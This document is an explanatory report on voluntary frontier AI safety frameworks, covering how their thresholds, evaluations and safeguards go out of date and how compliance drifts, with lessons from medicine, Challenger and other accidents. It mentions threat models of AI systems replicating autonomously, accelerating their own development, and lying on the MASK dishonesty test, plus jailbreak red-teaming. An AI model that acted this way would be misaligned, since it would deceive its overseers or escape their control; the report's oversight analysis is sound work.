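# Keeping Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks Current and Followed

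## What voluntary AI safety frameworks are and how they are meant to work

A voluntary AI safety framework is a published set of safety rules that an organisation adopts without a law requiring it to. The best known come from companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In its framework, a company names the abilities it would consider dangerous in a model, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. It then describes how it will test for those abilities and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the idea that year, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

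The term "voluntary" is less accurate than it was, because California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for documents like these. Some companies keep a second document for that purpose. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices line up with the new legal requirements, while keeping its older voluntary framework as the foundation.

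### Company frameworks, joint pledges and technical standards

Three companies set the pattern for company frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came first, followed by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The core of the RSP was what Anthropic (2026) describes as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a stated level of ability, the company should introduce stricter protections. The other two frameworks work in broadly the same way. Each company writes its own document, decides what counts as dangerous, and can change the text when it likes.

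A joint pledge is a shorter text that several companies sign together, usually with a government as host. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised at the White House to test models inside and outside the company before release, protect the files that make up a model from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, were a different sort of pledge. Sixteen companies signed them and four more joined later. The signatories mainly promised to write frameworks. Each would set and publish thresholds for severe risk, and hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below them.

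The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and the deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish their frameworks. Zhu (2026) collected every public version of these documents for *Silent Revision*, a preprint from the Oxford Internet Institute. Seven of the companies' earliest versions date from 3 to 17 February 2025.

Technical standards come from standards bodies and apply to far more than frontier models. In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is organised under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, lists what an organisation needs in order to manage AI responsibly, such as assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets it.

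Who controls the text strongly affects how it ages. A company can update its own framework in weeks, but it can weaken the framework just as easily. Nobody updates a pledge, so the 2023 signatories still have the original wording. Committees revise standards slowly, but the standards remain usable because they are general. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets no threshold for dangerous biology skills, so it has no such threshold for new models to make obsolete, but companies also can't use it to decide when to hold a model back.

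### How many companies have published one

Twelve companies have published voluntary AI safety frameworks, according to the latest count, which Zhu made in September 2026. The March and December 2025 editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same twelve. Only some of the frameworks have changed since then.

| Company | First version | Newest labelled version |
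|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | July 2026 (v3.4) |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 (v2) |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April 2026 (v3.1) |
| Naver | June 2024 | July 2026 (v2.0) |
| Magic | July 2024 | none since the first |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 (v2) |
| G42 | February 2025 | none since the first |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | none since the first |
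| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | none since the first |
| NVIDIA | February 2025 | none since the first |

The dates are those in Zhu's corpus. Five of the twelve companies have never issued a second labelled version.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a framework. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leaves out two Seoul signatories that published something: IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose document concerns AI that runs on its devices. It lists six other signatories as having published no framework at that point: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

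The twelve documents also differ in content. In December 2025 METR checked them for nine common elements. All twelve included protections for released models, some form of oversight, and a plan for updating the document. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. METR counted an element if it appeared at all, which is a much easier test than whether it would hold up under pressure.

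### One model from test to release decision

OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in August and September 2026, and the basic terms are easiest to follow in a real case.

A safety framework starts with a list of dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how an AI system could plausibly lead to severe harm. OpenAI then uses the threat model to set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

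OpenAI uses two risk levels, "High" and "Critical", and METR reproduces their wording. A model is High if it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced that risk. A model is Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, whatever its release plans. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, while a Critical one could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little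 or no human guidance.

To find out what a model can do or tends to do, the company runs tests called evaluations. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it no tools, allowed it only one attempt, and left in place the training that makes it refuse. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, and without it a low score is weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's December survey include a commitment to elicitation, fewer than for any other element.

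OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported the first result on Astra. After evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. The finding was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards anyway. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, and most frameworks contain two kinds. One kind prevents theft of the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run the trained model, and the other limits what users can get a released model to do. Help Net Security reported that the safeguards for Astra included isolated testing environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights and extra monitoring. OpenAI paused any activity involving Astra that did not meet the new requirements.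 It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's cyber abilities before deployment.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and attached stronger safeguards to the release. A release gate is a check that a model must pass before further training, internal use or release. In this case, OpenAI could still release Astra, but only after judging its safeguards sufficient. Under a voluntary framework, the company makes that judgement about its own safeguards.

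When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and records how the company applied its standing framework to that model. One of METR's examples is the February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had measured how much the model helped novices in biology, how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on a public set of biology questions. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers the risks of its models together.

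### What Anthropic hoped its policy would do

When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in 2026, it set out its original reasons for adopting the policy. Making launches depend on safeguards was meant to ensure that staff built them. Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top" in which competitors adopted similar rules and governments later turned them into law. It expected that a model crossing one of the policy's thresholds would serve as a warning and give the company hard evidence to show governments and rivals. One company could not provide adequate protection alone at the highest levels of ability, and Anthropic hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models reached them.

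Anthropic's assessment of its RSP is mixed. It reports that the policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, as intended. To meet its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3), which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, it built better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It activated the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic also credits the RSP with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". According to the dates in Zhu's corpus, OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. This timing is consistent with Anthropic's claim but doesn't prove it, because METR was promoting the same idea to the whole industry.

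The thresholds mostly failed as alarms because Anthropic could not tell whether models that came close had crossed them. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, much as OpenAI later did with Astra, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

### The life of a rule, and three ways it fails

A rule in one of these frameworks goes through five steps. Zhu quotes an example from the 2024 framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company. Naver aimed to evaluate its AI systems every quarter for the risk of losing control of them, or sooner if a system's performance had increased sixfold.

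1. Someone writes the rule. Naver published this one in June 2024.
2. Managers turn it into tasks. For a rule like Naver's, they must decide which measure of performance counts towards "six times", who runs the tests, and how much staff time to set aside each quarter.
3. Staff apply it to actual systems, on the date it falls due.
4. Someone checks that they did, and that the results led to action. Ideally this person does not work for the team that ran the tests.
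5. The company revises the rule. In July 2026 Naver replaced the quarterly rhythm and the sixfold trigger with an impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. Zhu classes the change as a weakening.

A rule is outdated when people can follow it to the letter and no longer get the protection it was meant to provide. The problem starts at the first step, because every rule reflects an understanding of the technology at the time of writing. Staff usually notice the problem at the third step, and it becomes a failure at the fifth, when nobody updates that understanding. For example, Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the results can't show whether the risk is low or high. OpenAI ran into a broader version of the problem. In August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached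 or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

An ignored rule still fits the technology, but people skip the work it requires, cut it short or do it late. This happens mainly at the third step. It can also start at the second, when nobody turns a published commitment into a task, so the rule is broken without anyone deciding to break it. Often there is no single breach, and daily practice gradually drifts from the written procedure. The fourth step is meant to catch this, which outsiders can seldom do themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared Seoul signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) but could not establish how far Google DeepMind and Meta had put their published frameworks into practice.

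A rule is burdensome when it takes more money, time or attention than its safety benefit justifies. The burden arises at the second step, where one broad sentence can become weeks of recurring work, and staff feel it at the third. A rule can require a lot of work without being burdensome. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards took serious engineering, but the company calls the effort reasonable for what it got.

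When a rule goes out of date, people can easily stop following it. An outdated test is no longer informative but takes just as many hours, so people under deadline pressure skip it first. The remedies can also conflict, because more frequent reviews keep a rule current but add to the work.

All this makes it necessary to separate two meanings of "complying". Procedural compliance is doing the steps a framework prescribes, whether or not they lower risk. Substantive compliance is achieving the level of safety that the steps were there to secure. The December 2025 framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how far apart they can be. Its criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things that contradict its own beliefs. So a model that lied in 49 per cent of the test's cases would pass. The company would have run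 the test, met the threshold and followed its procedure, and then released something about as honest as a coin toss. (xAI did say that it planned to add thresholds based on other tests.)

Outside reviewers have complained about this sort of gap across the industry. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual safety practice, and said companies still lacked measurable thresholds, among other things. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five companies with fuller frameworks but says these have "weak teeth", partly because some still lack quantitative thresholds. The xAI case suggests that a quantitative threshold doesn't help much if the company makes it too lenient. In June 2026 xAI replaced the MASK figure with a general test of whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of security,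 so outsiders can no longer work out what result would count as a fail.

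## How thresholds, tests and required safeguards go out of date

A rule in a safety framework can go out of date in four ways. Models may become so capable that they all pass its test, which then no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers may find better methods than the one it prescribes. The danger may turn out to work differently than expected. Or the rule may depend on a threshold that nobody can measure.

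Anthropic's RSP has examples of all four, and the company usually explains its changes. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog that goes back to September 2023. These explanations come from the company itself, which has an interest in calling a demanding rule obsolete when it drops one. But outside evaluators have since run into at least one of the same problems, which makes the technical reasons easier to believe.

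### Models pass the test

If a model fails a test of dangerous ability even though the testers tried hard to get it to succeed, that is some evidence that the model is safe. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may be dangerous or the test may be easier than the real task. Once every new model scores near the top, the results provide almost no information, and researchers call the test saturated.

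Scores on public benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, can climb quickly. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions written by experts from over 100 fields. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that leading systems answered about 5 per cent of its questions correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25 per cent later that year. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, the best results rose from about 10 to about 25 per cent over the same months.

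GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, was much closer to saturation. Leading models' scores had risen from about 75 per cent in December 2024 to 85 per cent, leaving at most 15 points to distinguish later models.

None of these is a safety test, but some safety tests have already stopped being informative, including Anthropic's quick biology tests. Anthropic also tests how much of its own AI research and development (AI R&D) a model could do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second Risk Report, says the best task-based tests of this had saturated by August 2026. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but in the blogger's view "with noticeably less conviction".

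Anthropic had tried to prepare for this. Its first policy relied on tests chosen in advance, but in October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from each capability threshold. Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Staff can now switch to a harder test without amending the policy, but they still have to find one.

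### Better methods replace the prescribed one

The first RSP set the effort testers had to put into elicitation at 1 per cent of compute, the computing power that goes into a model. A rule like this stops a company from running a half-hearted test and reporting a reassuringly low score. It is also easy to audit, since anyone with access to the records can check whether the testers used the 1 per cent.

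The amount of computing power used in testing is a poor measure of how much ability testers have brought out, because some of the most useful techniques need little of it. A team could use its full quota and still miss them. In chain-of-thought prompting, testers get the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In best-of-N sampling, the model makes several attempts and the testers keep the best one. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked these basic techniques, although it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

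Anthropic dropped the 1 per cent rule in October 2024, on the grounds that new research can make a specific method outdated. Testers must now match the effort the company would expect from a potential adversary. Later events support the decision, since a rule based on compute would not have kept up with the way models improved in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the year's gains came largely without bigger training runs, because developers had started using reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to improve their models' reasoning.

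The same revision removed the 6x safety buffer, which had a different weakness. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a company triples its compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Tests had to flag a model by the time its effective compute reached about one-sixth of the level at which it would become dangerous. Because Anthropic repeated its tests after every fourfold increase, a model that passed one round could not, in theory, cross the threshold before the next.

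The buffer only works if testers can predict from today's scores what a model with six times the effective compute will do. Anthropic found that it couldn't do this with confidence. In one domain, its staff had relied on observation and rough estimates rather than tests designed to establish the buffer. The company now asks for informal estimates of how further scaling and research will change a model's results.

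A margin of this kind is still worth having, and Anthropic calls it "an aspirational goal". The company judged that going without one posed minimal risk while abilities were rising smoothly with scale, but conceded that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Losing the 1 per cent rule matters less, because staff could have followed it perfectly and learned very little.

### The threat model proves wrong

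Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability of an AI system to acquire money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and keep going without human help. The first RSP treated this as a capability threshold, so any model that reached it would automatically need the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded the threshold to a "checkpoint". When a model reaches a checkpoint, Anthropic evaluates it further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but doesn't automatically have to do anything else.

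Anthropic said it had picked the original threshold to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It had since come to believe that replication ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for ASL-3. The match does look odd in hindsight, because ASL-3 mainly guards against weapons misuse and theft, which have little to do with a model that acts on its own. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that significantly speed up AI development, because progress could then become too fast for it to evaluate the risks.

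A changed threat model can make a required safeguard obsolete too. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders or those controlled by a state. The weapons scenario behind the standard involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

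Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In March 2025 the threshold concerned models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Since a revision in May 2026, Anthropic has asked whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. It compares the result with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline is sensible because a comparison with "existing tools" would become more lenient with every model release.

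Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether changes like these weaken a policy than they would with a saturated test, where they can look up the benchmark scores. A threat model is an argument about what attackers would do, and a company can explain a revision in the same words whether its reasons are good or merely convenient.

### Nobody can measure the threshold

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its AI R&D threshold. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two the following March, with one level for models that fully automate entry-level research work and another for models that dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it was then testing for, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

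Later that month, in version 3.0, Anthropic changed the threshold to AI fitting two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. This could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic reworded the threshold to make clear that it meant how fast models improve.

The difference between productivity and model progress can be large. METR later investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over roughly the past year, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and may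 be far too high. Even if it is several times too high, Anthropic would have been well past a doubling of productivity while still close to the threshold for model progress.

In July 2026 Anthropic reworded the threshold again, deciding that it would not be met if AI only kept progress at its old pace. This could happen if easy discoveries were running out, so that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, and AI tools doubled it back. AI would then be making an enormous difference, but Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might well stay steady. Anthropic also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

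The July text offers two ways to meet the threshold. In the simpler one, models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The alternative is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
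- The automation of research or engineering is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to, say, more staff or more compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling that rate means two years' growth in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

This is far more precise than the February wording, but it is still hard to tell whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has to compare the actual pace with the pace in a world where AI had contributed little, which nobody can observe. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's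 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

More data did little to settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's later estimate was 1.9, but the critical value of two is well within its 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also measured against Anthropic's pace before October 2025, which is not quite the AI-free baseline in the policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, records that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic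 co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in documents for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Its grounds, as quoted by Zinner, were "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count progress that it expects but has not yet seen.

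A good reason to allow forecasts is that benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admits that in the past it has noticed a significant speed-up only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to Zinner, this included forecasts for future models. McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to protect trade secrets and avoid showing rivals how to go faster.

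### How fast medical guidance goes out of date

Medicine has had written guidance for much longer, and two well-known studies measured how long it stays current. Both used survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating how long an event takes to happen, even when it hasn't yet happened to everything in the sample.

Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines*, examined 17 clinical guidelines still in circulation from a US government agency. They surveyed members of the panels that had written the guidelines and searched the literature for newer evidence. They classed a guideline as outdated if the new evidence and the experts' judgement together showed that it needed an update. Seven guidelines needed a major update and six a minor one. Three were still valid, and the researchers could reach no conclusion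 on the last. They estimated that a tenth of such guidelines are outdated after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years.

Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, studied 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005. A systematic review combines the results of all the trials on one medical question. The researchers looked for clear signals that a review needed updating, such as a new trial result that changed the statistical significance of a main finding or changed the size of an effect by at least half, or news of a harm that would affect doctors' decisions. The median time to the first signal was 5.5 years, but 23 per cent of the reviews had one within two years, and 7 per cent were already out of date on the day of publication. Reviews on heart disease went out of date much faster than the rest.

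The figure of five or six years doesn't apply to AI. A drug's effects change little from year to year, so guidance on it goes out of date because doctors learn more. AI developers keep changing the systems that the rules describe, and some also optimise their models for the benchmarks, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Bengio and colleagues first published the International AI Safety Report, probably the nearest AI equivalent to a systematic review, in January 2025 and had to issue an update before the end of the year.

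The evidence is also harder to obtain. Shekelle and Shojania could search published trials, but much of the evidence on the AI R&D threshold is confidential. Researchers also can't calculate survival times from the dates when companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and Amazon issued none, but this doesn't show that Amazon's rules have stayed current longer.

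Parts of an AI safety framework probably go out of date at uneven rates, as medical reviews do. Some reviews went out of date almost at once, which the median hides, and the rules in a framework likewise have very different lifespans. A commitment to protect model weights from thieves can stay sound long after a test in the same framework has saturated. Shojania's approach of deciding in advance what counts as a signal that a review is out of date would also suit AI. For a test, the signal might be a score above which the results no longer affect any decision.

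### Precise or durable wording

Anthropic has usually responded to outdated rules by making their wording less specific. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of the RSP backed their if-then commitments with a promise to pause if the required protections were not ready in time. For future levels of ability, Anthropic now asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low. It found specific lists of controls "overly rigid".

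This kind of wording does last longer. "Match the efforts of likely adversaries" will still make sense as elicitation techniques change, whereas "1 per cent of compute" was out of date within about a year. Such wording also spares staff from work that no longer serves a purpose.

A requirement without a number is much harder to check, however. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic could tell that it had fallen short on the 6x buffer because the policy contained a number. A developer that has to provide only "informal estimates" can fail in a comparable way only by providing none. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

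Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low. METR, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The two sides disagreed about whether an argument was good enough; with a numerical rule, they could at least have argued over a measurement. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the "central principle is trust".

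Anthropic's precise rules never bound it as tightly as they seemed to. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. But precise rules still have a real advantage over vague wording that almost any conduct could satisfy, because outsiders can see when the company misses a number or removes it.

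The better compromise is to be exact about the result and leave the method open. In February 2026, Anthropic set such a goal for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It undertook to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The goal did not specify a technique, so no new technique could make it obsolete. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic assessed its own result, but an outside reviewer with access to both sets of findings could repeat the comparison.

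Checking whether such a goal has been met requires a real comparison. For jailbreaks, Anthropic could test its defenses against hundreds of bounty hunters. For the AI R&D threshold, it would need a comparable company whose researchers had never used AI. Without one, METR and Anthropic were still unsure whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July, even after two rounds of more careful wording.

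## Why written safety procedures are followed less over time

An up-to-date rule has no effect once people stop following it. The oldest AI safety frameworks have existed for only about three years, too short a time to show much about how compliance changes. Older fields have struggled with the problem for decades. Some researchers have reconstructed accidents in detail and developed theories of how practice departs from written rules over time. Others have compared what organisations said they were doing with pollution records, surgical deaths or what observers saw on site.

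### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. An O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets, had failed in the cold. NASA, the US space agency, had known for years that hot gas eroded these seals in flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains how it came to accept this, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. It works roughly like this:

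1. A part behaves in a way its designers did not intend, and engineers notice.
2. They investigate, fix what they can and judge the remaining risk acceptable. For the O-rings, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant.
3. The shuttle flies and comes back, which looks like proof that they judged correctly.
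4. When the problem recurs, engineers compare it with the damage they accepted last time. Slightly worse damage now seems normal, and the cycle starts again.

The warnings were hard to interpret. A flight with damage might be followed by one without, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents looked like freak events, and others happened so often that NASA came to see them as normal. NASA did stop flying when it found an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. It kept flying with ambiguous problems because a thorough investigation would have taken time and money that the launch schedule did not allow.

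NASA had many people whose job was to catch this. Before each launch, a four-tier review examined the engineers' risk assessments, and anyone could challenge them. But the reviewers depended on the project teams for data and analysis, so they usually ratified the teams' conclusions. The internal safety office got its money and authority from the organisation it oversaw, and couldn't run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but visited too rarely. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way NASA's structure kept the seriousness of the problem from the people responsible for oversight, without anyone needing to hide anything.

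Vaughan also found that NASA's staff took rules very seriously and, having followed every procedure, believed they had done everything possible for safety. Procedural compliance stayed high while substantive compliance fell. An auditor who looked only for skipped steps could have missed the main problem, which was that the definition of acceptable damage had widened.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. Foam had been coming off for years, and NASA had come to accept that too. The agency had made many changes after Challenger, but some of them did not last. Reforms can weaken over time, just like the procedures they are meant to repair. Funding rose at first and was then cut, NASA reduced its safety staff and handed more of their work to contractors, and each safe return made those cuts look reasonable. NASA had also never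 given its new safety office the direct authority that the Challenger commission asked for.

If Vaughan is right, tolerance for a known problem should grow in small steps, each following an apparent success, until insiders find ordinary what would shock outsiders. Newcomers should at first notice more than their colleagues, as outsiders would, and then stop noticing. *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study in hospitals, describes a clinician who joined a hospital and thought its process for obtaining blood for transfusions was looser than elsewhere. He said that after a while you just accept that this is how it works.

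### The Black Hawk shootdown and practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots had mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* notes that the fighters were operating under the control of an airborne radar plane whose crew was there to prevent such mistakes.

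Scott Snook, an army officer, studied the case for his book *Friendly Fire* and attributed it to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The drift begins when people design rules for the worst case, in which every unit has to coordinate closely with every other. On most days, helicopter crews, fighter pilots and radar controllers don't need to coordinate that closely, and the rules get in the way of their work.

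Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes the drift away from written procedures as a conflict between "global" rules, which stay the same everywhere, and "local" tasks, which keep changing. Workers find that they can't follow every rule and still do the job, so they develop workarounds, which eventually become normal practice. In Iraq, army helicopters routinely entered the no-fly zone before fighters had swept it, contrary to written orders. Their crews also used a different electronic identification code from the one the fighters expected.

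None of this did any harm while the units operated separately, but each group still assumed that the others were following the written procedure. When the fighters and helicopters met, they no longer had the coordination they needed, which the rules had been designed to provide.

Practical drift can occur without a known defect or a dismissed warning, and a team may have excellent reasons for every change it makes. According to the theory, problems will develop where the work of different teams meets and stay hidden until an unusual event forces the teams to rely on one another. At an AI company, this could happen where one team's test results are supposed to trigger another team's safeguards.

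Leveson, Allen and Storey also analysed this accident, as a lack of adequate control over safety at each level of the organisation, from the people in the air to those who commanded them. Their explanation is compatible with Snook's but puts less weight on gradual change. One accident isn't enough to tell which is more useful.

### Rasmussen's model of pressure on the safety margin

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) proposes a more general model, in which a workplace is a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second makes the workload unbearable, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

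People constantly move around inside this space because no set of instructions settles every detail, so they try different ways of working. Rasmussen compares these small variations to the random movement of gas molecules. Two pressures give the movement a direction. Managers reward efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for the easiest way to do the job to avoid excessive workload. Both pressures tend to push work towards the third boundary, the limit of safe performance. People usually know when a job costs too much or tires them out, but they may not know how close they are to an accident.

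Several layers of protection can make it harder to notice that people are following procedures less. If a team neglects one safeguard, nothing happens, because the others still work. Over time the safeguards are likely to degrade together, and one team's margin for error comes to depend on what other teams have neglected. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Changes to the ship had reduced its stability, trucks and passengers exceeded the planned loads, managers pressed for faster departures, and the crew had altered its docking procedure. People in different departments made these decisions, and none of them could see the combined effect.

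The model implies that if investigators fix only the immediate cause of an accident, another small variation will probably set off the next one. It also predicts that people will use up extra safety margin by working faster or with less care. Safety campaigns can counter the pressure to save money and effort, but only while they last, because that pressure never stops. Rasmussen thought it more promising to make the boundary of safe operation visible and give people practice at working near it.

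He had little faith in demanding that workers follow instructions exactly. Strikers sometimes disrupt an organisation simply by working to rule, which would be impossible if its rules described how the work normally gets done. People also often bypass procedures without intending harm, and sometimes with good intentions, according to *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a paper on community pharmacies. So a count of deviations by itself is weak evidence of how dangerous a workplace has become.

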